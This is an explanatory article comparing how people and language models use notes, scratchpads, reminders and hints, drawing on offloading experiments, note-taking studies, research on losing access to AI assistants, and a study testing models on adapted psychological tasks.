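# Notes, Scratchpads and Hints as External Aids to Reasoning in People and Language Models

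## What counts as an external aid

An external aid to reasoning is text, or some other record outside the reasoner's own processing, that someone writes or supplies to make a task easier. People use shopping lists, calendars, rough working on paper and a teacher's hint about which method to try. Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, now use similar aids. They write out intermediate steps before they answer, keep running notes during long jobs, read instruction files, and receive hints in the text of a question. Engineers have borrowed much of the vocabulary for these aids from psychology, but it only partly fits models because people and models lack different things.

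### Offloading and working memory

Psychologists call people's use of external aids cognitive offloading. Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, define it as physical action that changes what information a person must process to do a task, so that the task takes less mental work. For example, a shopper who writes a list no longer has to remember the items. A reader can tilt their head to read a page that lies at an angle, which takes less effort than rotating the image mentally. Gilbert gave both examples when Mickes, in *For a cognitive boost, offload it*, asked what the term covers.

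In *Get the unbalance right*, Florean, Stragà and colleagues (2026) distinguish offloading that only moves the body, such as tilting the head, from offloading that changes something in the world, such as writing a note. The difference matters because a note leaves a record that can get lost, go out of date or mislead its next reader. In *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*, Finley (2025) uses "external memory" to mean information stored outside a person's brain. Paper and computers can hold a lot of information for a long time, and consulting it does not distort it the way recollection distorts memories. But other people can tamper with these records, and the owner still needs ordinary memory to know that they exist, where they are and how to interpret them.

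People need such records because working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about, is small. According to Finley's summary of the research, it can hold about four chunks, give or take one, where a chunk is a group of items the person treats as a single unit. The contents last about 15 to 20 seconds unless the person rehearses them.

Working memory has to maintain information, which means holding it, and manipulate it, which means selecting from it, updating it and acting on it. Davis, Crowell and colleagues (2018), in *Complementary topology of maintenance and manipulation brain networks in working memory*, varied both demands within one task. Volunteers saw a set of letters and then had to alphabetize them mentally during a five-second delay. More letters increased the maintenance load, and the manipulation load depended on how many moves the sorting took. For example,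 B A C D needs one move, while D C B A has the same number of letters but needs more. Each load separately increased errors and slowed responses. Writing the letters down would have removed the need to maintain them, but the volunteers would still have had to sort them.

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) takes a related point from the cognitive scientist Donald Norman. A shopping list replaces the task of recalling the items with the easier task of recognizing them on paper, without enlarging anyone's memory. On this view, judging an aid means asking what task remains once the reasoner has it, and whether the reasoner can do that task.

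### What a language model has in front of it

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or a piece of one. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) defines a model's context as the tokens that go into a single run of the model, and the context window as the hard limit on their number. Many writers also use "context window" for the text itself. *Context windows*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, for example, uses the term for all the text the model can refer to while it generates a response, including the response. The window holds up to a million tokens on Anthropic's current models, including Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* estimates that this is about three copies of *Moby-Dick*.

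Apart from the text in its context window, a model has only what training left in its parameters, the numbers that make up the model. Training may have given it the rules of chess, but cannot have given it the position in today's game, so that has to be in the window. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes the text that fits in the window as everything the model can see.

Nothing else carries over from one call to the next. OpenAI describes each request to its models as "independent and stateless". A chat feels continuous because the application resends the whole conversation with every new message, and the model processes all of it each time (*Mutable Transcripts*, 2026). OpenAI can also store the conversation on its own servers so that the developer doesn't have to resend it, but the model still processes the earlier tokens and the developer still pays for them.

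*On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a guessing game in which a player picks a number between one and ten and is then asked whether it is greater than five. If a person answers honestly, that implies they have a number in mind. A model may also respond that it has picked a number, but if the number appears nowhere in its context, it is hard to see what its next answer could be based on.

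Applications work around the limits of the context window by having the model write summaries and notes. When a conversation grows too long, the software can replace the history with a summary written by the model, which engineers call compaction. Memory features carry notes from one conversation to another. In Anthropic's illustration, a user states a preference on Tuesday, the model writes it down, and the software inserts that note at the start of a new conversation on Thursday.

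A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working at length before it answers. Together AI's *Reasoning*, a guide for developers, describes the output as a chain of thought followed by a final answer in a separate field. According to OpenAI, the working can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, and it takes up room in the context window like any other text. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra rejects requests that set the reasoning effort to "none". With such a model, an experimenter can vary the amount of working but cannot remove it entirely.

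### Scratchpads, notes and hints

A scratchpad, also called a "chain of thought", is the set of intermediate steps that a model writes out before it answers. A model multiplying 37 by 24 might write that 37 × 20 is 740, that 37 × 4 is 148, and that the total is 888. The scratchpad lets the model compute in steps, using each written result in the next step, without any information from outside. Theorists have worked out in some detail when this should matter.

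A note records facts, state or conclusions that its writer already knows, for use in later steps. Two examples are "boxes 2 and 5 are empty" and "the customer wants a refund, not a replacement".

A hint gives the reasoner new information. A pattern hint names the kind of rule or method to look for without giving the answer, as when a teacher suggests comparing the rows before the columns. An answer hint states or encodes a final answer, which may be right or wrong.

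The same text can be a scratchpad, a note or a hint, depending on how it is used. A scratchpad becomes a note if it stays in the context after the answer, which depends on the model. By default, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models carry their reasoning into later turns, while its earlier models do not. Anthropic's newer models also keep their reasoning, which most of its older models discarded. Similarly, a line that one model writes as a reminder to itself is a hint to a second model that never saw the evidence behind it.

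For any aid, it helps to ask who wrote it, when they wrote it, what it adds, and whether it is still true. A reader could ask these questions about the line "the payment tests take ten minutes to run" in a shared project file, for example.

- *Who wrote it?* A developer who timed the tests is a better source than a model that guessed, and a model that reads its own earlier guess may take it for an established fact. If outsiders can edit the file, the line could also be a deliberate plant.
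- *What does it add?* Possibly nothing. If the log of the last test run is already in the window, the line only makes the text longer.
- *When did the writer write it?* The line may date from before or after the last big change to the tests, and unless the writer dated it, a reader cannot tell.
- *Is it still true?* If someone has since cut the tests to one minute, the line has become a stale note, one that was right at the time of writing and that a later event has made wrong. The fidelity that Finley counts among the strengths of external memory works against the reader here, since the file reproduces the old figure perfectly.

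People and models differ most in what an aid adds. A person's notes supplement a working memory that holds about four chunks, while a model in the middle of a conversation already has the entire history as text. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) adapts three psychological tests for language models. In one test, the player opens boxes in search of a hidden token and has to remember which boxes are used up. Because a model keeps nothing between calls, the researchers had to send it the record of past moves at every turn. The model therefore didn't have to maintain that information, and the test measured only how well it manipulated it. A note that just repeats the history doesn't reduce what a model has to remember, so any benefit has to come from something else.

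A note might contain information that has already been partly processed. Haznitrama and colleagues considered giving the model a summary of the current state instead of the raw moves, but decided against it because they wanted the model to work out the state itself. A note can also remain available after compaction or in a new conversation, when the model can no longer consult the original text.

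A model can't always use the text in its window, which complicates the contrast between a forgetful person and a model with everything in view. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall decline as the number of tokens grows, an effect engineers call context rot, and *Context Compaction Theory* says the usable length is often far below the official limit. *Unable to Forget* (2025) examined interference, in which outdated information gets in the way of newer information. Models with more parameters resisted it better, while the nominal length of the window had no significant effect. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) likens the standard window to a passive, read-only buffer, whereas human working memory actively selects and transforms what it holds. A model may therefore have the right fact in its window and still pick out the wrong one, and a short note near the end of a long history could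 plausibly help.

### How to measure an aid's effect

In the basic experiment, researchers give a reasoner the same items with and without the aid and take the difference in performance on each item. This cancels out differences in difficulty between items. The design suits models unusually well because a model that keeps nothing between calls can attempt the same puzzle a hundred times. A person who has seen a puzzle once will remember it, so psychologists have to use matched puzzles or separate groups.

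In an invented example, a model answers 24 of 40 questions correctly (60%) without a note in its context and 28 (70%) with one. The ten-point gain is a difference of only four correct answers.

Those four answers might have changed even without the note, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. If a second run without the note gives 27 right answers, the score has moved by 7.5 points with no change in the set-up. This variation between identical runs is called the noise floor, and a measured effect smaller than it is not evidence that the aid made a difference. The noise floor can be very high. Haznitrama and colleagues ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro three times on an easy picture version of the box test, scored from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.41, and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the runs scatter around their average, was 0.38.

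A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one in the data if the aid does nothing. Suppose that in the invented example four answers changed from wrong to right and the other 36 stayed the same. If the note did nothing, each change was equally likely to go either way, so the probability that all four would go in the same direction is 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 0.125. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05, so this one is not significant. Six changes, all in the same direction, would be significant, with a p-value of about 0.03.

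The same ten-point gain can also come from more changed answers. If seven answers improved and three got worse, the net gain is still four, but p rises to about 0.34.

A confidence interval shows how large or small the true effect could reasonably be. If an experiment were repeated many times, about 95% of its 95% intervals would contain the true value. For seven gains and three losses among 40 questions, the interval runs from about −6 to +26 percentage points, so the note could be harmful or very helpful. With 400 questions and the same proportions, it would narrow to roughly 5 to 15 points. A large p-value therefore does not show that an aid is useless, because a small experiment often cannot distinguish a useless aid from a useful one.

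Published comparisons do not always pair results by item. Haznitrama and colleagues subtracted each model's score without an aid from its score with the aid, then tested whether the average difference across models could be explained by chance. For notes on the harder picture version of a card-sorting test, they obtained p = 0.052. This is almost as strong as evidence with p = 0.048, although only the latter falls below the 0.05 threshold for significance. They reported about ten such comparisons, and the more comparisons a study makes, the more likely it is that at least one will fall below 0.05 by chance. If a study tested twenty aids that had no effect, one on average would still fall below it.

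## What people gain and lose by offloading

People who can write something down, or put an object where they will see it, usually do better at the task at hand. Psychologists have also studied whether people offload at the right times and what they can still do once the aid is gone, and those findings are less encouraging.

### Rotating a piece to see whether it fits

In the video game Tetris, shapes made of four squares fall one at a time onto a pile, and the player slides and rotates each one to fill complete rows. Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, chose the game because it leaves so little time. In their version, a shape fell one square every 200 milliseconds at first and every 100 milliseconds at top speed. Human players rotated the shapes more often than they needed to place them, even though a player with so little time should work out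 the best position mentally and then press only the necessary keys. Kirsh and Maglio built a program, RoboTetris, that does choose the position first and then makes only the necessary moves.

Kirsh and Maglio argue that some of the extra rotations save thinking. Pressing a key shows the shape in its new orientation, so the player doesn't have to imagine it. They call this an epistemic action, a physical action whose main function is to reduce the memory, number of steps or chance of error in mental work. A pragmatic action, by contrast, brings the player physically closer to the goal. Sliding a shape to the wall and back is epistemic because the player can count key presses from the wall to be sure which column the shape is in, though the move achieves nothing on the board.

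Kirsh and Maglio also held that such moves become more common as players improve. Destefano, Lindstedt and Gray (2011), in *Use of Complementary Actions Decreases with Expertise*, doubted this, because practice should make mental rotation faster and the extra key presses less worthwhile. They recorded 59 players who had entered tournaments at a fan convention, with best qualifying scores from 867 to 236,305, and counted the extra moves under five definitions. Experts hardly used the moves under any definition. Under the two most lenient definitions, the moves became more common as scores rose among weaker players, then declined at higher scores.

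Neither side can tell what a player intended from a log of key presses. Someone who slides a shape right and then left may be checking its position or may have changed their mind about where to put it.

The two groups also disagree about which rotations count as epistemic. In Kirsh and Maglio's version, each new shape came into view gradually, and they counted rotating it early to reveal hidden parts as epistemic. Destefano and colleagues object that the player could not have worked out the hidden parts by thinking, so the rotation didn't replace any mental work. It provided information that the player lacked, as a hint does, whereas rotating a fully visible shape is more like using a scratchpad.

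### Reminders in the laboratory

Psychologists who study memory for intentions, such as posting a letter on the way home, traditionally forbade participants to use reminders. *Strategic offloading of delayed intentions into the external environment* (Gilbert, 2014) describes a task designed to allow them. Ten numbered circles appear in a box on a screen, and the participant drags them to the bottom edge in numerical order. Before starting, the participant learns that one or three of the circles must go to a different edge, for example number 3 to the top. It takes several seconds to reach the first of these circles, and by then the instruction is easy to forget. The participant can set a reminder by dragging circle 3 close to the top edge at the start. Gilbert compares this to leaving an object by the front door so as not to go out without it.

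In the first experiment, 100 online volunteers completed 20 trials each, and half of them answered an arithmetic question in the middle of every trial. People set more reminders when they had to remember three instructions than when they had to remember one, and the interrupted group set more than the uninterrupted group. Accuracy was above 88% in every condition and did not differ significantly between the two groups.

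Gilbert then locked the circles in place for another 100 volunteers so that nobody could set reminders. This time interruptions did reduce accuracy, so the interrupted people in the first experiment had apparently used reminders to compensate. However, most individuals set reminders either nearly always or hardly ever, which the averages don't show.

In a later experiment, Gilbert tested whether the ten-second circle-dragging task predicts how well people remember everyday plans, such as a doctor's appointment. Participants received a web link that would earn them small bonuses if they visited it two, five and seven days later. Performance on the circle task predicted these visits better than more traditional laboratory tests did, although the correlation was weak.

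Gilbert had explained the reminder strategy to participants in these experiments. Boldt and Gilbert (2019), in *Confidence guides spontaneous cognitive offloading*, left the explanation out for about half of their 363 participants. Their cover story about "charging" the circles was meant to make people feel free to move them. The uninstructed group still set reminders and benefited from them, but set them less often than the instructed group.

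### When a reminder is worth its price

Reminders take time and effort to set up, and nobody needs one for every routine activity. Researchers could not tell from the original circle task whether a person was using too many. *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2022) describes a later version, the optimal-reminders task, in which participants earn 10 points for each instruction they carry out from memory and fewer points for each one they carry out with a reminder. The lower value changes from trial to trial, and participants choose between memory and reminders each time.

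Suppose someone carries out 60% of the instructions from memory and 100% with reminders. Memory then earns 0.6 × 10 = 6 points per instruction on average. If reminders pay 5 points, the person should rely on memory, and if they pay 7, the person should use reminders. At exactly 6 the two are equally good. More generally:

break-even offer = 10 × (accuracy from memory ÷ accuracy with reminders)

If reminders worked only 95% of the time, the break-even offer would rise to about 6.3 points. The experimenters measure both accuracies by making each participant use memory on some trials and reminders on others. They then use the participant's free choices to estimate the offer at which that person switches to reminders. The reminder bias is the break-even offer minus this switching point, so a positive bias means that the person chooses reminders at some offers where memory would earn more points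 on average.

People usually use reminders more than they should, though they lose few points by it. In the first experiment of *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* (Ngai and Gilbert, 2026), participants could earn 10 points for each instruction they remembered unaided, or fewer points with reminders. Untrained participants should on average have switched to reminders at 6.66 points, but they switched at 5.06. Their average accuracy was about 65% from memory and 97% with reminders. Someone with those accuracies who accepts 6 points to use reminders earns about 5.8 points per instruction instead of 6.5.

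Whether someone shows the bias depends on how good their memory is as well as how many reminders they set. Sachdeva and Gilbert (2024), in *Intention offloading*, point out that the same rate of reminder-setting could be excessive for someone with a good memory and inadequate for someone with a poor one. The break-even calculation accounts for this by using each person's own accuracy.

The bias arises partly because people underrate their memories. In an experiment that Gilbert and colleagues review, participants first did the task from memory and predicted how well they would do, and later could set reminders. Their accuracy and confidence each independently predicted how many reminders they set. In one version, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was practically zero (−0.01), yet less confident people still set more reminders.

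Underconfidence cannot fully explain why people use too many reminders. *The effect of metacognitive training on confidence and strategic reminder setting* (Engeler and Gilbert, 2020) describes an earlier experiment in which a group made overconfident by easy practice and positive feedback still used too many. People may dislike the effort of remembering. When experimenters paid participants according to the points they scored, the bias toward reminders shrank but did not disappear. People may also prefer a reliable result to a higher average, in which case some of what looks like a mistake is caution.

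### Teaching people to judge their own memory

Engeler and Gilbert tested whether correcting people's underconfidence in their memory would reduce their excessive use of reminders. Half of the 116 participants predicted their accuracy before each of nine practice trials, and afterwards learned their actual score and whether they had over- or underestimated themselves. This trained group then underestimated its unaided memory by less than one percentage point, compared with about 15 in the control group. But both groups still used too many reminders, and the bias was if anything larger in the trained group (1.64 points against 1.16).

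The participants in that study received a fixed payment, so they had little reason to make the effort to remember. Ngai and Gilbert repeated the training with only five practice trials and a £1 bonus for everyone who scored in the top half. Among 164 participants, the average reminder bias was 0.81 points with training and 1.60 without it.

Ngai and Gilbert's second experiment gave four groups, 416 participants in all, progressively more of the training. Participants in the first group only practised, those in the second also predicted their scores, and those in the third also learned their actual scores. The fourth group received the full training, which also told participants whether they had over- or underestimated themselves. The training had no effect on the measure they had specified in advance. The average bias was 0.79 points in the group that only practised and 1.13 in the fully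 trained group.

Absolute bias, which measures how far people are from their break-even point in either direction, did fall. It was 2.42 points with practice alone, 1.86 with predictions and scores, and 1.99 with the full training. Making predictions without seeing the scores had no significant effect.

The absolute measure makes sense because some people set too many reminders and others too few, so training that corrects both mistakes can leave the average unchanged. But Ngai and Gilbert had not preregistered this analysis, and they compared groups with one-tailed tests, which make it easier to reach significance in the predicted direction. The evidence that a few rounds of feedback improve people's estimates of their own memory is therefore much stronger than the evidence that feedback improves their use of reminders.

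### What happens to the memory itself

A shopper who writes a list may not remember it if the list gets lost. Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021), in *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, measured this kind of forgetting with the pattern-copy task. The participant sees a pattern of 12 pictures of everyday objects on one side of a tablet screen and rebuilds it on the other side. Only one side is visible at a time. Participants can memorize several pictures before switching sides, or rely on the screen and look back for almost every picture. Twelve pictures are too many to hold in working memory, so everyone has to look back sometimes.

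People differ in how often they offload. In *Individual differences in cognitive offloading*, participants with a larger short-term memory capacity opened the original pattern less often when copying it. The correlation was −0.27 in one session and −0.40 in another.

Grinschgl and colleagues changed how much people offloaded by making it slower to look back at a pattern they were copying. For half of the 172 participants, the original pattern took two seconds to appear. These people looked back less and memorized more, but they did worse at the copying, even after the researchers subtracted the waiting time. After 20 patterns, participants took an unexpected memory test in which they had to rebuild the patterns without seeing the originals. The people who had faced the delay did better. The researchers had assigned the delay at random, so the difference can't be due to people with good memories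 choosing to offload less.

In everyday life, people often know that they will need the information again. In a second experiment, again with 172 people, Grinschgl and colleagues announced the memory test in advance. Offloading still went with worse memory, so knowing about the test was not enough to prevent the loss. In a third experiment, they forced some participants to offload as much as possible, and those who knew about the test almost completely avoided the loss. People who intend to learn can apparently use the capacity that offloading frees up to do so.

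Grinschgl and colleagues also describe a study in which people remembered word lists less well when they expected to have the lists later, although everyone studied the words in the same way. Expecting an aid can evidently reduce learning before anyone uses it.

But offloading can also help people remember other material. Storm and Stone (2015), in *Saving-Enhanced Memory*, had people study a computer file containing a list of words, and then a second file. When participants saved the first file before opening the second, they remembered more of the second, because they no longer had to keep the first list in mind while learning the next. The benefit disappeared when saving was unreliable or when the first file contained too little to interfere with the second.

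### Writing notes and having them

Taking lecture notes makes a student select and rephrase the material, and it leaves a record to revise from later. Di Vesta and Gray (1972), in *Listening and Note Taking*, called these the encoding and external storage functions. The reminder experiments are almost entirely about storage, since participants aren't expected to learn anything by dragging a circle to the edge of a box.

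Researchers separate the two functions of note-taking by comparing students who take notes but cannot reread them, students who revise from somebody else's notes, and students who take notes and revise from them. Kiewra and colleagues (1991) made this comparison in *Note-Taking Functions and Techniques* and found that the students who did both recalled the most.

Taking notes without reviewing them helps only a little. *What Limits the Encoding Effect of Note-Taking?* (Kobayashi, 2005) combined 57 studies and found an average advantage of about 0.22 standard deviations over not taking notes, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. A second meta-analysis (Kobayashi, 2006) found a considerably larger advantage for taking notes and then reviewing them, so most of the value of notes seems to depend on reading them later. Writing may help so little partly because it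 competes with listening, since a student who is still writing down one point can miss the next.

The best-known claim about note-taking is that students learn more when they write by hand than when they type. It comes from Mueller and Oppenheimer's *The Pen Is Mightier Than the Keyboard* (2014), in which students watched recorded talks and took notes in longhand or on a laptop. In the first experiment, the two groups remembered facts about equally well, but the laptop users did worse on questions about concepts. They also wrote more and copied more of the speaker's exact words. Mueller and Oppenheimer argued that people who write by hand are too slow to transcribe a talk, so they have to summarize it, which makes them process what they hear.

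Later replications have mostly found the same difference in the notes, but not in learning. *How Much Mightier Is the Pen than the Keyboard for Note-Taking?* (Morehead, Dunlosky and Rawson, 2019) found no consistent difference in test performance between the groups, even with an added group that took no notes. *Don't Ditch the Laptop Just Yet* (Urry and colleagues, 2021) closely repeated the first experiment. Laptop users again wrote more words and copied more of them verbatim, but did no worse on the quiz. Urry and colleagues also combined their results with those of similar studies and found no clear advantage for longhand.

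Whether students learn more by handwriting notes than by typing them is not entirely settled. *Typed Versus Handwritten Lecture Notes and College Student Achievement* (Flanigan et al., 2024) pooled 24 studies and found an advantage for handwriting of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Handwriting may well help a little in ordinary courses, but the original explanation, that verbatim copying leads to poorer understanding, is doubtful because studies repeatedly find the copying without the poorer understanding.

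### When an AI assistant is taken away

A list or a reminder stores what a person already knows, while an AI assistant can also do the work itself. Someone who is supposed to be learning how to do that work therefore has more to lose by offloading it to an assistant.

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, studied how using a language model affects programmers' understanding of their own code. Each of 35 participants wrote one short program unaided and produced another with the help of a chat model. The researchers then planted errors in both programs for the participant to find. Participants finished the programming much faster with the model, but they took on average 20% less time to search the code they had written themselves and found 11% more of the errors in it. The sample was small and each program was a single method, so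 the gap could be quite different in a large project.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports larger experiments in which participants lost access to an AI assistant before being tested. In the first, online participants solved 12 fraction problems, and a randomly chosen group could consult OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. The model already had each problem and its solution, so participants could get the answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the sidebar without warning, and everyone faced three more problems alone. The assisted group solved 57% of these, compared with 73% for the control group. The assisted group also skipped more (20% against 11%), although there was no penalty for a wrong answer.

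That comparison was flawed because Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and a weak participant with an assistant could pass this filter by copying answers. The assisted group may therefore have contained more people who were bad at fractions. In a second experiment, they based exclusions on a test taken before the assistant appeared, and analysed 585 participants. The gap shrank to 71% against 77% but was still statistically significant. The difference in skipping (10% against 7%) was not significant. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the assisted group answered 76% of the final questions correctly and the control group 89%.

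After the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the assisted participants how they had used the model. Groups that gave different answers had scored about equally well on the initial test but performed very differently at the end.

| How participants used the assistant | Share of the assisted group | Final problems solved | Final problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
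| For hints or clarifications | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% | not reported |
| Control group, no assistant | – | 77% | 7% |

People who asked for hints did about as well as people who had no assistant, and the loss was concentrated among those who asked for answers. But participants chose how to use the model. The 89% result in the group that ignored it shows how much this matters, because an unused chat window cannot have made anyone better at fractions. More motivated people probably asked for less help and would have done better at the end anyway.

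Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment, summarized in *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026), in which they decided what kind of help each high-school student received while practising mathematics. Students with unrestricted access to ChatGPT did better during practice than students without it, but worse on the later exam. A version that guided students and withheld full solutions prevented this loss, but did not raise exam results above those of students who had practised without AI.

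Maier and colleagues sought the same protection without withholding anything. Their 704 participants also practised fractions, and those with an assistant received only guidance unless they explicitly asked for the complete answer. Fewer than 40% of those given the plain assistant ever asked for one. On the final test, the plain-assistant group scored 62% and people who had practised alone scored 65%, a difference that was not significant. The study could easily have missed a loss as large as the one in Liu and colleagues' second experiment, so the two results do not contradict each other.

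The studies also differed in whether participants were warned. Maier and colleagues told them beforehand that they would take the test without help, whereas Liu and colleagues removed the assistant without warning. In the pattern-copy experiments, people who knew what was coming could avoid most of the harm from offloading, and the same may be true here.

Some of Maier and colleagues' participants also received comments after each problem on how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their own practice. The comments roughly halved the odds of asking for a complete answer. People who had requested one answer also requested the next 70% of the time without the comments and 56% of the time with them. Those who received the comments also did somewhat better on the final test, scoring, for example, 67% compared with 62% for the plain assistant group. The evidence for this improvement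 is borderline, since its 95% confidence interval just includes zero.

A scheme that awarded fewer points for answers obtained with more help made people consult the assistant less overall, but it did not significantly reduce requests for complete answers or improve test scores.

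## People and models on the same tests

Reminders save people from having to remember things, but it is less clear how a note helps a model that already has the record in its context window. Haznitrama and colleagues examined this with NeuroCognition, the three adapted psychological tests from the first section. They gave the tests to ten models and to small groups of people, then tried two aids on the models: notes that the test program wrote, and hints about which patterns to look for.

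### The three tests

Raven's Progressive Matrices, which John Raven published in 1938, test abstract reasoning. The player sees a three-by-three grid with the bottom-right figure missing and must work out the rules that govern the rows and columns. NeuroCognition has a picture version and a text version, in which each cell holds a string of characters. In an invented example, the first row reads abc, abcde, abcdefg, the second reads 123, 12345, 1234567, and the third begins XYZ, VWXYZ, so the missing string must be seven capital letters. Both versions have a multiple-choice format with eight options. The text version also has a format in which the player writes the string and a program checks it against the rules.

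In the box search, the player opens boxes one at a time to find a hidden token. Cambridge Cognition's *Spatial Working Memory (SWM)* describes the original test, in which people look for yellow tokens in up to 12 coloured squares on a screen. When the player finds a token, another appears in a box that has not yet held one. If box 3 was empty and box 5 held the token, the next token can be in box 3 but not in box 5. The player has to keep two lists, one of boxes that have held a token and one of boxes opened since the last find, and clear the second list after every find. The easy version has 8 boxes and one kind of token. The hard version has 12 boxes and two kinds, so the player has to find 24 tokens.

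The box-search score runs from 0 to 1:

score = share of tokens found × (1 − wasted moves ÷ valid moves)

A move is wasted if it opens a box that cannot hold a token, reopens a box the player knows is empty, or points to a place with no box. Replies that the program cannot accept as moves do not count as valid. OpenAI's o4-mini found every token in the hard text version, using 79.3 moves on average and wasting 15 of them, so its score was 1 × (1 − 15 ÷ 79.3), or 0.811.

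The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test measures how flexibly people think. According to Millisecond's *Wisconsin Card Sorting Test (WCST)*, Esther Berg developed it for a master's thesis in 1946. The player matches a card to one of four others by an unstated rule, such as colour, shape or number of symbols. The player is told only whether the match was right, and the rule sometimes changes without warning. If a player matches two red triangles to two green triangles and is told the match is wrong, the rule can be neither number nor shape, so the player should try colour. The hard version adds background colour as a fourth possible rule.

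The card-sorting score also runs from 0 to 1. For models that completed every rule, the published scores fit a simple formula:

score = average over the rules of (5 ÷ number of cards used to complete the rule)

Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.861 on the easy picture version, which is the score the formula gives for completing five rules in six cards each and a sixth rule in five cards. The formula does not reproduce the scores of models that left rules unfinished, so it cannot be the full definition. It does show why nobody scores close to 1, since a change of rule normally causes at least one error, however well the player reasons. GPT-5 scored 0.848 on the easy text version, although it completed all six rules and never persisted with an old one.

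### What people gained from a record of their moves

Eleven people did the box search and the card sorting with and without a record of their past moves and the feedback on them. They were not allowed to take notes. The record raised their average box-search score from 0.900 to 0.981 (p < 0.001). It helped most on the hard versions, raising the score on the hard text version, for example, from 0.838 to 0.970. When asked about their mistakes, they said they had forgotten which boxes they had opened.

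Card-sorting scores rose by only 0.056 (p = 0.011). A player with a record of past matches doesn't need to remember them but still has to infer the rule, which the record doesn't include.

These p-values overstate the evidence. Haznitrama and colleagues used a test designed for independent groups, but all the scores came from the same 11 people. Practice could also explain part of the gain if people used the record in their later sessions. Still, the box-search scores with the record were almost perfect, and the participants' explanation of their errors fits the result.

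### How the models compared

Models received the full record at every turn, so the fair comparison is with people who could also see their own record. On the hard text version of the box search, five of the ten models beat the human average of 0.970, and the other five scored between 0.536 and 0.866. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro wasted no moves.

Most models had much more trouble with pictures. On the easy box search with pictures alone, people who had the record scored 0.992 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.000, but xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.014. On average, 51 of its 64 moves pointed to places with no box. In card sorting, Grok equalled the human average on the hard text version (0.825) but scored 0.077 on the hard picture version, where people scored 0.813. A model that cannot tell where the boxes are or what is on the cards will do badly even if it keeps track of its moves well.

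Haznitrama and colleagues also checked whether the same conditions were hard for people and for models. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro matched people about as closely as people matched each other. For the other eight models, the correlation with people was near zero or negative. A negative correlation means that a model tended to do relatively well where people struggled.

The tests may not measure the same abilities in models as in people. A model's average score on the three tests correlated strongly (0.86) with its average on 11 standard benchmarks, so NeuroCognition may partly measure general capability. Scores on the picture matrices correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles, although only six models had results on both. But the box search correlated only moderately with a long reading task (0.43), card sorting correlated weakly with a test of task switching (0.24),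 and neither correlation was significant.

### A list of possible patterns

The pattern hints had no significant average effect on matrix scores in any of the three formats: multiple-choice text (p = 0.177), text in which the model wrote the answer (p = 0.45), and pictures (p = 0.666). Most of the ten models' scores changed little, and a few fell.

Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that the models struggle with the abstract reasoning itself, not with knowing which patterns to consider. The wording of the hints makes this less convincing. In the text version, the hint listed the kinds of rule that any puzzle in the set might use, such as restrictions on the type of character, lengths that increase in steps, even or odd counts, and alphabetical order. The picture version had a similar list, which included rotation, changes of colour and shapes that combine across a row. The list was the same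 for every puzzle, so it did not identify the rule in any particular one, and it probably helped much less than a more specific hint would have.

The experiment therefore shows that a general list did not help much. It did not test a more specific hint, but other experiments have. The models had room to improve on the picture matrices, where even the best, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-235B, solved only about half. However, a list of rules will not help a model that misperceives the shapes.

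### Switching reasoning off

Four models did better on the multiple-choice text matrices with their reasoning switched off (p = 0.021). Haznitrama and colleagues suggest that the wrong options confuse the model during long reasoning. Switching reasoning off had no clear effect when the models had to write their own answers (p = 0.83) or when the puzzles were pictures (p = 0.173).

Two of the models in the study, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 Fast, sometimes reasoned for so long on the matrices that they reached their output limit. A model that runs out of space before answering gets no credit, even if its reasoning was sound. The researchers also couldn't fully turn off reasoning in every model. Gemini 2.5 Pro has no setting for this, so they instructed it to respond immediately.

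The result is also one of ten comparisons across the study's experiments with hints, notes and reasoning. If none of these changes had an effect and the tests were independent, at least one of the ten p-values would still be 0.021 or lower about one time in five. Haznitrama and colleagues did not correct for this. The simplest correction, which divides the usual threshold by the number of tests, would require p < 0.005, and none of the ten results is close to that threshold.

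### Notes in the box search

In the experiment with notes, the test program added notes to its message after every move. They listed the boxes that had held each kind of token and the boxes the model had opened. Because the program wrote the notes, they could not contain the model's mistakes.

The average effect was not significant, either on the hard text version (p = 0.161) or on the easy version with both pictures and text (p = 0.842). On the hard text version, however, the average conceals a pattern:

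| Model | Score without notes | Score with notes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.994 | 0.964 | −0.030 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.983 | 0.973 | −0.010 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.980 | 0.965 | −0.015 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.866 | 0.826 | −0.040 |
| o4-mini | 0.811 | 0.935 | +0.124 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.760 | 0.782 | +0.022 |
| GLM 4.6V | 0.574 | 0.803 | +0.229 |
| GLM 4.5V | 0.536 | 0.851 | +0.315 |
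| Average | 0.813 | 0.887 | +0.074 |

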